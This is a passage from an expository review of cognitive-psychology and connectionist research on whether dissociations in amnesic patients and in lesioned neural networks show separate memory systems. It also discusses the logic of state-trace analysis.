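Palmeri and Flanery questioned whether the patients needed to remember anything from the training to classify new patterns. Nobody can tell old patterns from new ones without having seen the old ones. But in the classification test, half the patterns are variations on one prototype and the rest are unrelated to each other. Someone who never saw the training patterns might notice that some of the test patterns resemble each other, and call those the members.

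In *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, Palmeri and Flanery asked students to identify words that flashed briefly on a screen. They then told the students that dot patterns had also flashed, too fast to see consciously, and gave them Knowlton and Squire's tests. No dot patterns had been shown. Recognition was at chance, but classification was 60.4% correct. The students accepted 70.9% of the prototypes, 61.3% of the low distortions, 51.4% of the high distortions and 36.6% of the random patterns as category members.

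| Group | Correct on classification | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic patients | 59.9% | Poor, but above chance |
| E.P. | 61.1% | Chance |
| Students tested after a week | 57% | Reduced |
| Students who saw no training patterns | 60.4% | Chance |

Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, then ran a larger version with 88 students, including groups who had actually seen training patterns. Training greatly improved recognition but made no significant difference to classification. To find out how much people could learn from the test itself, Flanery also took it ten times without training, with a new prototype each time, and scored 81.3%. She knew how experimenters construct such patterns, so her score is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary participant would achieve.

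In a similar control in 1993, Knowlton and Squire asked people to imagine that they had seen a series of patterns. Unlike Palmeri and Flanery's students, these people classified at chance. Palmeri and Flanery suggest that they doubted whether the task was possible, since they tended to call every pattern a non-member. The students, however, believed they had seen something, as an amnesic patient would.

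This is the best reply to the argument from E.P. He would not need any lasting memory of the training patterns, only the ability to keep the last few test items in mind. In *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, Palmeri and Mack (2015) point out that amnesia spares this ability. But a test that people can pass without training is also poor evidence for exemplar models. Nosofsky and Zaki had explained the classification scores entirely by similarity to the training patterns, and these students had none to remember.

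Palmeri and Flanery proposed fixing this by using distortions of a second prototype as the non-members. People without training might then notice two clusters, but they couldn't know which one was the category.

The same control is useful for neural networks. An image classifier whose weights stay fixed during the test can't learn from the test items, but a language model that receives all the items in a single prompt can, because earlier items influence its answers to later ones. Before concluding that such a model learned a category in training, researchers should give the same prompt to a model that never trained on it.

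### The defence of separate systems

People who learn during the test may also have learned from training. In 2006 Bozoki, Grossman and Smith tested patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, which damages memory structures in the brain, on drawings of invented animals. Some patients studied training animals first and others went straight to the test. Those who had studied were better at telling members of the category from non-members. When the researchers subtracted what people could learn from the test alone, the patients had gained about as much from training as healthy people of their age.

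This subtraction assumes that people learn as much from the test with training as without it. Someone who learned the category beforehand may have no reason to look for one during the test. The items people classified were also animals with easily named features, such as stripes and long necks, whereas Palmeri and Flanery found no benefit from training with dot patterns. Still, the result is direct evidence that memory-impaired people can learn something about a category from training.

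Defenders also deny that classification was the easier test. Healthy people scored about 60% on it and 80% on recognition, so by the usual standard it was harder. This refutes a crude version of the single-system argument, but not Nosofsky and Zaki's. They claimed that recognition depends more heavily on telling similar memories apart, and a test can be hard overall without relying much on that ability.

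Smith and Minda (2001), in *Journey to the Center of the Category*, raised a different objection to the exemplar model, based on how steeply acceptance falls as patterns get further from the prototype. The studied patterns were all high distortions, so they surround the prototype at a distance, and the prototype is only slightly closer to them than a low distortion is. Comparing new patterns with the studied ones should therefore produce a shallow slope, whereas comparing them with the prototype should produce a steep one. The observed slopes were often steep, and prototype models fitted them well while exemplar models fitted them poorly.

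Smith and Minda also objected to the similarity ratings that Nosofsky and Zaki used to fit the exemplar model. The people who gave those ratings had just classified the same patterns in an experiment. If they had formed a prototype, it could have influenced their ratings, and the exemplar model would then have included information about the prototype. When Smith and Minda replaced the ratings with physical distances between the dots, the model fitted Knowlton and Squire's data badly.

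Exemplar theorists have answers to both objections. Curtis's simulation uses randomly generated features and no human ratings, and it still reproduces the main results. Zaki and Nosofsky (2007) found strong effects of learning during the test and argued that the usual interpretation of steep slopes needs rethinking. The prototype appears four times in the test, along with 20 patterns very close to it, so anyone who adds test items to memory will become more likely to accept it. Palmeri and Flanery's students had no training, so training patterns can't explain why their acceptance rates fell by 34 points from the prototype to the random patterns.

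Defenders of the idea that people store categories in two ways also have evidence from brain imaging, which a purely behavioural model doesn't address. In 2003 Reber and colleagues scanned healthy people while they classified dot patterns. Some had known during training that there was a category to learn, and others had only pointed to the central dot. The first group showed more activity in the hippocampus, which is important for remembering particular events. The second showed a larger drop in activity in a visual area at the back of the brain. But the groups had done different things while studying the patterns, so the difference in activity may come from how they looked at the patterns rather than from separate kinds of storage.

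### Harder tests, and a model that failed

If one system supports both recognition and classification, amnesic patients should struggle to classify items when the task demands finer distinctions. In *Categorization and recognition performance of a memory-impaired group*, Zaki, Nosofsky and colleagues (2003) gave patients the original task and found the usual pattern of impaired recognition with relatively preserved classification. They then asked the patients to learn two categories of dot patterns at once. By the final blocks, the patients scored 55% and healthy people scored 63%.

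Defenders of the separate-systems theory reply that this was a different kind of task. Participants knew there were categories and received feedback after each answer, so healthy people had reason to memorise examples deliberately. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any deficit in classification could then be taken as a sign that the task used the damaged system.

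*Amnesic Patients Show Superior Generalization in Category Learning* (O'Connell, Myers and colleagues, 2016) reports another experiment with two categories, in which the patients did better than healthy people. Each item was a group of 12 coloured icons. A typical member of a category had at least nine of that category's icons, while a less typical one, called a high distortion, had only seven or eight. Nine patients with damage to the hippocampus and nine healthy people learned the training items about equally well. On new high distortions, the patients scored 63.9% and the healthy group 53.9%.

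The samples were very small, and when the researchers added 24 younger volunteers to the comparison group, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. But Gluck and Myers had predicted the effect in 1993 from a network model of the hippocampus. In their model, the hippocampus makes items with the same label seem more alike and items with different labels less alike. This helps with typical items but makes generalisation drop off more sharply for unusual ones. O'Connell and colleagues note that the lower sensitivity that Nosofsky and Zaki proposed could also explain the result, because an unusual item that resembles almost nothing in a healthy person's memory may still resemble the right category in a patient's.

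If the patients' advantage is real, the results form a crossover, because the same patients were much worse than the healthy group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, scoring 13.5 against 23.9. But a difference in sensitivity alone could produce this crossover, since higher sensitivity can improve memory for particular items and harm generalisation to unusual ones.

Single-system models have also failed to reproduce a pattern reported in patients. People identify a briefly flashed word more easily if they have seen it recently. Amnesic patients benefit in this way even from words they can't recognise, and researchers have reported the opposite dissociation in other patients, who recognise words but don't get this benefit. Curtis tried to reproduce this double dissociation in simulations and in experiments that shortened healthy people's study time. Both methods reproduced the single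 dissociation but not the double one.

Varying $L$ alone could hardly have done so, because better storage should help with both identifying and recognising a word. A single store might still explain the results if a second parameter affected only one of the tests, but the account would then come close to the kind of single system that Ashby and Ell consider hardly different from two. Curtis's attempt to explain how amnesia affects the completion of word beginnings also mostly failed. Other single-store models, including simulations with recurrent networks, have reproduced various dissociations, but each reproduced a different set.

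### Where the dispute stands

Several laboratories have replicated the basic finding with other groups of patients and other materials. Its interpretation remains in dispute, though in 2017 Curtis described the view that memory consists of multiple systems as dominant. Some defenders of that view accept that Knowlton and Squire's comparison was seriously flawed because it used 40 similar patterns for classification and five dissimilar ones for recognition. Nosofsky and Zaki's model depends on this difference. A better experiment would use the same patterns for both tests, but this is difficult to arrange. If the new patterns in the recognition test belong to the same category as the old ones, the test may be too hard for patients, and if they don't, people can pass it by classifying.

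More recent work has made it less clear where the boundary between systems would lie. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* (2023) describes a simulated hippocampus with two pathways. The network learned to classify sets of cards about as well as healthy people do when only one pathway was working, but stayed close to chance when only the other was. The paper simulated amnesic patients, whose injuries vary in kind and extent, by averaging the two damaged versions. On this account, the hippocampus, which is damaged in amnesia, contains a pathway for learning categories, and patients may classify well because some of that pathway survives.

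## Can one undivided network produce a dissociation?

Researchers can't count the memory systems a patient has, but they know how a simulated network is connected. If impairing a network with no separate systems lowers its score on one test much more than on another, then a dissociation doesn't prove that a patient has separate memory systems. Bullinaria points out in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that failing to find such a network would be less conclusive, since one might still exist.

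### A network that learns slowly

Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, used a simple recurrent network, a design for learning sequences that Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990. The network receives a string one letter at a time and tries to predict the next letter. Between the input and output units is a layer of hidden units. A further set of units, the context layer, copies the activity of the hidden units and feeds it back in with the next letter, so a prediction can depend on earlier letters as well as the current one. If $x_t$ is the current letter and $h_t$ the activity of the hidden units, then

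$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = f(Vh_t)$$

where $W$, $U$ and $V$ are weights, $f$ squashes each total into a fixed range, and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the prediction. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, found that such a network can learn to recognise the strings of an artificial grammar perfectly.

According to Curtis, Kinder and Shanks joined the network's predictions for a string into one list of numbers and measured how closely the list matched the actual string. The closer the match, the more likely the network was to accept the string. They treated classification and recognition as the same operation, so a well-predicted string counted as grammatical in the classification test and as familiar in the recognition test.

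After each prediction, training changes every weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is the learning rate. To simulate amnesia, Kinder and Shanks simply lowered $\eta$. The network then reproduced the patients' results in the artificial-grammar experiments, with classification largely spared and recognition impaired.

This is probably because many of the studied strings share the same pairs of letters. Training on each of these strings adjusts the weights in the same direction, so even a network that learns slowly can learn the common pairs. It gets much less practice on the features that distinguish one studied string from the others.

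In 2003 Kinder and Shanks applied the network to the double dissociation between recognising studied items and identifying them when they flash briefly. The input unit for the current letter normally had an activity of 0.9 and the others 0.1, but they used 0.7 and 0.3 to imitate a brief flash. They again modelled amnesia with a lower learning rate. The two patients with the opposite problem had damage to the occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, so Kinder and Shanks degraded the visual input further to model these patients.

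This reproduced the double dissociation that Curtis's model could not. Berry and colleagues (2008) cite it as a case in which one memory representation serves both tests. But producing the dissociation required two impairments, one of learning and one of vision, and neither involved damage to a second memory.

The psychologist Paul Reber objected that the network studied each string 100 times, mixed in with the others, whereas people in these experiments typically study an item once. The network needs this schedule because it overwrites what it learned before if it learns one item after another rapidly. Reber (2013) still found a common store difficult to reconcile with the evidence from patients, but acknowledged reports that damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, can also impair learning without awareness.

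Ritchie (2006), in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction*, objects that the learning rate affects the whole network, whereas the patients had lesions in particular places. Seven of the 13 patients in the first grammar experiment had confirmed or suspected damage to the hippocampus, and the other six had damage to the diencephalon, a different region deep in the brain. Ritchie argues that a model of amnesia must reproduce the cause of the deficit as well as the patients' scores. Kinder and Shanks wrote that they got similar results by removing some of the hidden and context units, but they did not report the details.

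This is a good objection to the network as a theory of amnesia, but it matters less for the logic of dissociations. Researchers had inferred two systems from the scores, and the network shows that one system can produce them. Ritchie also says that a connectionist model can match any pattern of results if it is large enough or adjusted in the right way. If so, neither the network's success nor the patients' scores are good evidence about the number of systems.

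### Damage to a small network

Bullinaria and Chater imitated lesions more directly, by removing units and connections. A typical network in their 1993 paper had eight input units, 16 hidden units and eight output units, and worked with strings of eight binary digits. It had to copy the input, but if the first four digits were all the same, it had to flip the last three. So 01101001 stayed the same, but 11110010 became 11110101. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 were exceptions. The table shows the error rates, in per cent, after different kinds of damage.

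| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling all weights together | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4 | 84.4 |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Removing one input connection | 0.4 | 50.0 |
| Removing another input connection | 41.5 | 0.0 |

The last two rows form a crossover. Removing one connection made the network get half of the exceptions wrong but almost none of the rule strings, while removing another made it get two fifths of the rule strings wrong but none of the exceptions. The network had learned both kinds of string together, and nothing in its design separated them. But neither score measures generalisation, because all 256 strings were in the training data. The exceptions also follow a small rule of their own.

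Bullinaria and Chater were cautious about this result. The network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, yet a few units and connections strongly influenced the output. Removing one of them could cause a dissociation even if it had no identifiable function on its own.

They even found dissociations in untrained networks with random weights. In 10,000 such cases, about one should have reached a significance level of 0.0001 by chance, but 85 did. This excess probably arose because their test treated errors on different strings as independent, although a single weight can cause errors on many strings. With a different task, they found far fewer dissociations than chance would predict. Relying on a significance test across the items in a single network is therefore risky. Training several networks from different starting weights would be a better check.

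### Larger networks

An output unit adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, and gives a 1 if the total is well above zero and a 0 if it is well below. If hidden unit $j$ has activity $a_j$ and connects to the output unit with weight $w_j$, its contribution as a share of the total is

$$C_j = \frac{w_j a_j}{\sum_k w_k a_k}$$

Suppose three hidden units contribute 6, −5 and 1, giving a total of 2. Removing the first changes the total to −4 and reverses the answer. If a hundred units each contribute a little, removing one barely changes the total. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a similar task. In the smaller network, many single contributions were larger than the total, but in the larger one very few were. Avoiding such reversals can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

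When Bullinaria and Chater used larger networks in a 1995 paper, the double dissociations became single ones, with damage consistently harming the exceptions more than the rule. Bullinaria explains this with a network that learns to read aloud. Training it on "dint" also improves its pronunciation of "tint", training it on "pint" makes "tint" worse, and training it on "comb" has little effect. Training on one regular word improves others in this way, so by the end of training regular words are further from the point at which the network would make an error. As damage increases, the irregular words tend to reach that point first.

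A single network of this kind should therefore lose exceptions before it loses the ability to pronounce new words. Two patients with reading disorders provide a check on this prediction. KT could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Reading an invented word requires generalisation, while reading an irregular word requires having memorised its pronunciation, so the two patients show something close to a double dissociation between generalisation and memorisation.

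Bullinaria's single-network models of reading reproduced KT's problem, including the tendency to pronounce irregular words as if they were regular. They did not reproduce WB's problem. Chater cites cases like WB's as an example of a single dissociation that challenges some network models.

The order of loss also depends on how often each item occurs in training. In a 1993 simulation of English past tenses, Virginia Marchman found that irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones, but the network had trained on the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Bullinaria then varied the frequencies in a network with 100 hidden units, 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, light damage mostly harmed the regular items and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. Bullinaria obtained a crossover by comparing suitable amounts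 of two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections.

So the earlier conclusion, that large distributed networks can produce only single dissociations, was too strong. Bullinaria thinks this balance between regularity and frequency could occur naturally, because irregular words tend to disappear from a language unless people use them often. Something similar could happen in a language model trained on one passage thousands of times and on a general pattern only rarely. If damaging the model impaired its use of the general pattern but spared its recall of the passage, the difference in frequency alone might explain the result.

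Real divisions can also be hard to detect in large networks. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network that does arithmetic, with 100 units used only for long multiplication, 100 used only for long division, and 200 others. If someone removes ten units at random, the chance of missing all the division units is about 5%. If they remove 40, it is about five in a million. Almost any substantial random damage would therefore impair both abilities, even though the network has a separate module for each. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (1991), Chater and Ganis damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules even when it has some.

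### Opposite deficits from one pathway

The title of Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) seems to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. Plaut studied a disorder in which people misread a word as another with a related meaning, such as "forest" as "tree". One patient, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Another, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones.

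The network learned to pronounce 40 words by going from letters to meaning and from meaning to sound. It represented each word's meaning as a set of features, with more features for concrete words than for abstract ones. It was an attractor network, in which activity passes back and forth until it settles into a learned pattern. This settling, which depended on an extra group of "clean-up" units, can correct a slightly wrong meaning. Because concrete words had more features, the network relied more on the clean-up units for them, and more on the direct pathway from the letters for abstract words. Damage to the direct pathway therefore mostly harmed abstract words, while damage to the clean-up pathway mostly harmed concrete ones.

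Bullinaria accepts the result but sees only a disagreement about whether the term "module" applies to the two pathways. The pathways contributed differently to concrete and abstract words, so damaging them had different effects. Still, inferring a separate store for each kind of word would have been wrong, because all the words used both pathways.

Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, looked for the same effect in a simpler network with one layer for letters, one for meanings and no hidden units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each version, and treated the 100 copies as patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one pathway at random.

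Damaging the connections from letters to meanings made most of the simulated patients do worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. Damaging the connections within the meaning layer harmed concrete words more in almost every case. So damage to a single pathway can produce a double dissociation, although damage to the other pathway in this network did not.

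Their criterion was generous, however. They measured how far the meaning the network produced was from the correct one, and counted any difference in this distance between concrete and abstract words as a selective deficit. The measure also favours abstract words when damage is severe. A network that produced no features would be further from the correct meaning of a concrete word than of an abstract one, because concrete words have more features.

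In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), Juola and Plunkett argue that a double dissociation can be the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage harms two abilities equally on average, but the difference between them varies from one network to the next. Among 100 damaged networks, about two will have a difference more than two standard deviations above the average, and about two will have one more than two standard deviations below it. If a researcher reported only these four networks, the results would look like a clear double dissociation.

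### Parts that specialise during training

A network can start undivided and develop divisions as it learns. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's task of copying and flipping digits. They removed each of the 16 hidden units in turn, restoring it before removing the next. In the average network, about five units mattered more for the exceptions and four for the main rule, so opposite deficits were routine. If single-system networks of this size produce opposite deficits so readily, finding them in such a network should hardly raise the odds that it has two systems.

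They then looked at what activated each unit. In one network, ten units responded to single digits of the input, and removing them mostly harmed performance on the main rule. Three others responded to the exceptional strings, and removing them harmed performance on the exceptions. The remaining three had no clear role, and removing them did little damage. The units had specialised during training, and the dissociations followed that specialisation quite closely.

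The behavioural results were more misleading on a second task, judging logical arguments. Removing one unit caused errors only on arguments containing "if … then", while removing another caused errors only on arguments containing "not both". The first unit also responded to "not both", but removing it caused no errors on those arguments, perhaps because other units made up for the loss. The test scores alone would have suggested a perfect double dissociation between two specialised units and missed part of what the first unit did.

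Medler and colleagues conclude that a network can show a double dissociation only if its parts are specialised to some degree. Bullinaria's crossover in the larger network may be a counterexample, because it depended on item frequencies and kinds of damage rather than on specialised units. But Bullinaria judged how distributed the network was by the size of each unit's contribution, and units that each contribute little could still have different roles.

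By Ashby and Ell's criteria, the three units that responded to exceptions are a component and not a separate system. They couldn't have produced the answers alone, because flipping the last three digits also requires information about those digits. Part of a larger network might count as a system if it could perform a task without the rest.

Sometimes a dissociation reflects a real division, but researchers misidentify what is divided. Some brain-injured patients have more trouble with irregular past tenses such as "took", and others with invented ones such as "wugged". Many researchers treated this as evidence for separate systems for memory and rules. Joanisse and Seidenberg, in *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, reproduced both problems in one model. Damage to its information about sounds affected generalisation to new verbs, and damage to its information about meanings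 affected irregular verbs. The division in the model was between sound and meaning, not between rules and exceptions.

In 1968 Iwai and Mishkin found that damage towards the back of a visual pathway in monkeys slowed the relearning of a simple distinction between a plus sign and a square, while damage further forward slowed the learning of eight pairs of objects at once. They attributed the first impairment to perception and the second to memory. Cowell, Bussey and Saksida, in *Functional Dissociations within the Ventral Object Processing Pathway*, reproduced this double dissociation with a model in which no layer was reserved for perception or memory. Its three layers represented combinations of two, three and four visual features. Layers with simple combinations mattered more for simple patterns, and layers with complex combinations mattered more for objects.

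Today's language models are far larger than any of these networks, so losing a single unit is less likely to cause a dissociation by accident. But researchers often search a language model for parts that, when disabled, affect one ability and not another. With so many possible combinations of parts, some may show this pattern by chance. Researchers can guard against this by using one set of test items to choose the parts and a different set to measure the effect of disabling them.

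## Can the number of systems be read from a plot of one test against another?

The networks in the previous section produced dissociations without having separate systems, so comparing two conditions, or two kinds of damage, is a poor way to count systems. State-trace analysis, Bamber's method from 1979, uses every condition in an experiment at once. Many researchers now use the version from Dunn and Kirsner's work on reversed associations. These researchers plot scores on one test against scores on the other, with one point for each condition, and check whether all the points lie on a single curve.

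### One quantity, one curve

Suppose a single quantity $\theta$, such as memory strength, determines the scores on two tests:

$$x = g_1(\theta), \qquad y = g_2(\theta)$$

If $x$ always rises with $\theta$, each value of $x$ can come from only one value of $\theta$, and that value also fixes $y$:

$$y = g_2\big(g_1^{-1}(x)\big)$$

The points must then stay on one curve, whatever the experimenter changes. If $y$ also rises with $\theta$, the curve never falls. We don't need to know the shapes of $g_1$ and $g_2$, so this avoids Loftus's problem that equal changes in score can reflect unequal changes in memory.

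The table gives invented results for two experiments in which people study patterns in a quiet or a noisy room. Each cell lists the percentage correct on recognition, then the percentage correct on classification. The experiments differ only in their results for the noisy room.

| Study time | Quiet room, both experiments | Noisy room, experiment 1 | Noisy room, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 65, 52 | 55, 51 | 50, 51 |
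| 2 minutes | 80, 60 | 70, 54 | 62, 58 |
| 3 minutes | 95, 80 | 85, 66 | 75, 72 |

A single quantity could explain all six results in experiment 1, because classification scores rise with recognition scores. When the results are ordered by recognition score (55, 65, 70, 80, 85 and 95), the matching classification scores are 51, 52, 54, 60, 66 and 80. The effect of noise on people who studied for one minute looks like a dissociation, since it lowers their recognition score by ten points and their classification score by only one. For people who studied for three minutes, noise lowers recognition by ten points and classification by 14.

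In experiment 2, noise lowers both scores at every study time, so comparing the two rooms at the same study time never produces a crossover. But people who studied for three minutes in the noisy room scored 75 on recognition and 72 on classification, while people who studied for two minutes in the quiet room scored 80 on recognition and 60 on classification. No rising curve can pass through both points, because each group did better on one test. So if both scores rise with memory strength, something besides memory strength must have changed.

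The two sets of scores must also overlap. If everyone in the noisy room had scored lower on both tests than anyone in the quiet room, a rising curve could have passed through both sets even if noise and study time had changed different quantities.

### Dissociations that fit a single curve

A dispute about how people learn categories produced many dissociations that could be re-examined. In a typical experiment, people sort patches of stripes that vary in width and tilt. In a rule-based task, a simple rule works, such as putting wide stripes in category A. In an information-integration task, the category depends on a combination of width and tilt that is hard to put into words. According to the COVIS theory, people learn rule-based tasks with a verbal system that relies on working memory, and information-integration tasks with a more automatic system that gradually links patterns to responses.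 Doing another task that occupies working memory at the same time should therefore interfere more with rule-based learning.

Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2010), in *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning*, re-examined an experiment that tested this prediction. The original results did not seem to fit a single curve. But three modified replications did, and so did the original data after the team excluded people who failed to learn the categories or did badly on the memory task.

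Averaging can create a second curve that no individual's results would show. Suppose everyone's scores on two tests lie on one rising curve through the points (50, 50), (72, 53) and (90, 70). In one condition, everyone scores 72 and 53. In another, half the people fail to learn and score 50 on both tests, while the other half score 90 and 70, so the averages are 70 and 60. The second condition's average is lower on the first test and higher on the second, so the two conditions' averages can't lie on one rising curve. This happens because the averages also depend on a second quantity, the share of people who failed to learn.

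Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied the method to 63 data sets from 28 papers that supporters of COVIS had cited. Because real scores contain random error, they used a statistical test that finds the closest set of points with the same order on both tests, then simulates experiments to estimate how often chance alone would produce a departure as large as the real one. The statistical test rejected a single curve in only ten of the 63.

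| Reported effect | Data sets | Single curve rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly on information-integration learning | 40 | 7 |
| Mainly on rule-based learning | 10 | 2 |
| On both, in different ways | 13 | 1 |

A single curve should have been most likely to be rejected in the last group, because the effects there often went in opposite directions. It was rejected for only one data set in that group, which came from an experiment on pressure. Some participants had to reach a target score for themselves and a partner to earn a bonus, and this pressure improved their information-integration learning but impaired their rule-based learning.

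Stephens and colleagues also re-examined evidence that people have separate intuitive and reflective ways of reasoning. Most of the original papers did not report how much scores varied between people, so they had to assume a value. Six of 16 tests rejected a single curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which they call optimistic, and none did with 20 or 30 points.

Failing to reject a single curve does not prove that one exists. Some of the experiments had only four conditions, which leaves few opportunities for two points to be out of order. But a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly reject about three of 63 true single curves, so a few of the ten surviving results may be false alarms. In another field, *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* reports that the method found more than one quantity behind tests of how people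 understand others' thoughts and feelings.

Gregory Ashby, a psychologist who helped develop COVIS, replied in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied* (2019) that nobody had treated any of the 63 results as conclusive by itself. He compares them to coin tosses, where one head is little evidence that a coin is biased but 63 in a row are strong evidence. COVIS predicted many of the dissociations in advance, but the alternative that Stephens and colleagues offered, an exemplar model called the generalized context model, makes no prediction about most of the manipulations.

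Defenders of state-trace analysis had already rejected this kind of argument, holding that even a hundred dissociations that each fit a single curve would provide no support for multiple systems. This seems too strong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of experiments show a dissociation if there are two systems and 60% do if there is one. Ten independent dissociations would then raise the odds of two systems about eighteenfold.

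But the 63 data sets are not independent. Many come from Ashby's own laboratory, and nearly all use the same two kinds of task, so a flaw in the tasks could affect many results at once. For example, if information-integration learning were more fragile, many manipulations would harm it more, but that could not explain why other manipulations mainly harm rule-based learning. An experiment that included both kinds of manipulation would be a better test, because the two effects would move the points off a single curve in opposite directions.

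### Two curves from one network

Even if the results require two curves, they might not require two systems. Yeates, Wills and colleagues tested this in *State-Trace Analysis* (2014) with a simple recurrent network, the design Kinder and Shanks had used to imitate amnesia. Like Kinder and Shanks, they changed only the learning rate.

The network had two input units, two output units and 20 hidden units, with 20 context units to feed the hidden activity back in. It received a sequence of flashes, each on the left or the right, and learned to predict the next one. The flashes came in groups of three, and the first two in each group were random. The third was always on the same side as the first in the "Same" task, and on the opposite side in the "Different" task. The network could therefore predict every third flash with certainty, but only by using information from two flashes earlier.

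Each network trained on 4,200 flashes, with a learning rate of either 0.15 or 0.4. To measure learning, the team subtracted a network's error on flashes that followed the rule from its error on flashes that broke it. They compared this difference with the same difference in control networks trained on sequences without a rule. For each learning rate, they plotted average learning on the Same task against average learning on the Different task at seven stages of training.

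They expected one curve, since a higher learning rate should only move the network along the same path faster, but they got two. At the higher rate, networks learned the Same task better relative to the Different task. A straight line predicting one score from the other explained 94.6% of the variance, and including the learning rate raised this to 98.1%. This analysis assumes a linear relationship, and a single quantity can also produce a bent curve, but the two curves were visibly separate on the plot.

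The team then simplified the network by removing the feedback, fixing the weights from the input to the hidden units, and supplying the previous flash directly as an extra input. Training could now change only one layer of weights. The learning rate still affected how much the networks learned, but all the points lay close to a single straight line, which explained 99.4% of the variance.

Yeates and colleagues conclude that a plot can reveal several processes inside what most people would call a single system. In the recurrent network, the weights into and out of the hidden layer both change, and the hidden activity becomes part of the next input. Changing the learning rate can shift the balance between these processes. The team therefore advise against treating two curves as evidence of two systems. They also advise against treating one curve as proof of a single process, because a manipulation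 might affect several processes equally.

The result doesn't contradict the mathematics of the method, because both the amount of training and the learning rate varied. In the simplified network, longer training and a higher learning rate had interchangeable effects, so the points stayed on one curve, but this was not true in the recurrent network.

The simplified network may also have produced one curve because the two tasks are so similar. With the previous flash as an input, the network only has to copy it in the Same task and reverse it in the Different task. For a network with one trainable layer, these are almost mirror images, so anything that speeds up one should speed up the other. Two less similar tasks might have produced two curves even in this network.

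### What the plot counts

Researchers have disagreed for years about how much one can conclude from a state-trace plot. Ashby (2014), in *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, argued that models in which only one parameter varies and models in which several vary can both produce any type of plot. If this is right, a plot alone cannot support any conclusion about the number of parameters or systems.

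Defenders of the method replied in the same year that it requires only the mild assumption that a score never falls when the quantity it measures rises. Without this assumption, they argued, hardly any experiment would be informative, because a higher memory score could just as well mean a weaker memory. They also argued that a single curve is informative, because it means either that only one quantity changed or that several changed without affecting the two tests differently. If further manipulations also produce a single curve, the second explanation becomes less likely. But they agreed with Ashby that the method cannot count systems, and they thought no statistical procedure could, because psychologists have no adequate definition of a system.

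By 2022 Ashby had accepted that a plot can help count varying parameters. In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) proved that if $r$ parameters vary and there are at least $r$ tests, the model's possible scores form an $r$-dimensional shape. The proof requires that small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the scores, and vice versa, and that no two parameter settings give the same set of scores. With two tests, one varying parameter produces a curve, while two or more can fill an area. Adding a third test distinguishes two varying parameters, which produce a surface, from three or more, which can fill a volume.

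Changing a single parameter can produce a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose the parameter is how much attention people pay to the width of the stripes rather than their tilt. In a rule-based task where only width matters, more attention to width always helps. In an information-integration task where both matter equally, performance peaks when people divide their attention equally. As attention shifts towards width, the two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions, so the plot looks like a hill. A researcher who assumes that a single parameter must produce a curve that always rises or always falls would wrongly conclude that two parameters had changed. This assumption is popular partly because, with only a few points, a hill is hard to distinguish from two separate curves.

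To show why the number of parameters doesn't settle the number of processes, Ashby and Bamber imagine firing a cannon on a flat plain. The experimenter varies the angle of the barrel, the weight of the ball and the amount of gunpowder, and measures the ball's greatest height, time in the air and distance. Without air resistance, these depend only on the ball's initial vertical speed $v_y$, its horizontal speed $v_x$, and gravity $g$:

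$$\text{height} = \frac{v_y^2}{2g}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{2v_y}{g}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{2v_xv_y}{g}$$

Three measurements depend on two varying parameters, so the points form a surface. But people can reasonably disagree about how many processes are involved. One person counts a single process, motion under Newton's laws. Another counts two, because the gunpowder and the ball's weight determine the initial speed while the barrel determines the direction. A third also counts two, but divides them into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not. They all accept the same equations, so no plot of the measurements could resolve their disagreement.

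What a plot can reveal also depends on which tests are chosen. Combining the first two equations gives a height of $gt^2/8$ for a ball that spends $t$ seconds in the air. A ball that stays up for four seconds therefore always reaches about 20 metres, whatever the gunpowder or the angle. Someone who plotted only height against time would see a single curve and could not tell that horizontal speed also varied, though a plot of distance against time would show it.

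### Formal definitions of a system

Ashby and Bamber wanted to show that the method couldn't count systems even with a precise definition of "system". They based theirs on how memory researchers use the term. A model has parameters $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r)$ and predicts a score on each of two tasks, $T_1$ and $T_2$. The two predictions form a system if any small change in one parameter changes both or neither.

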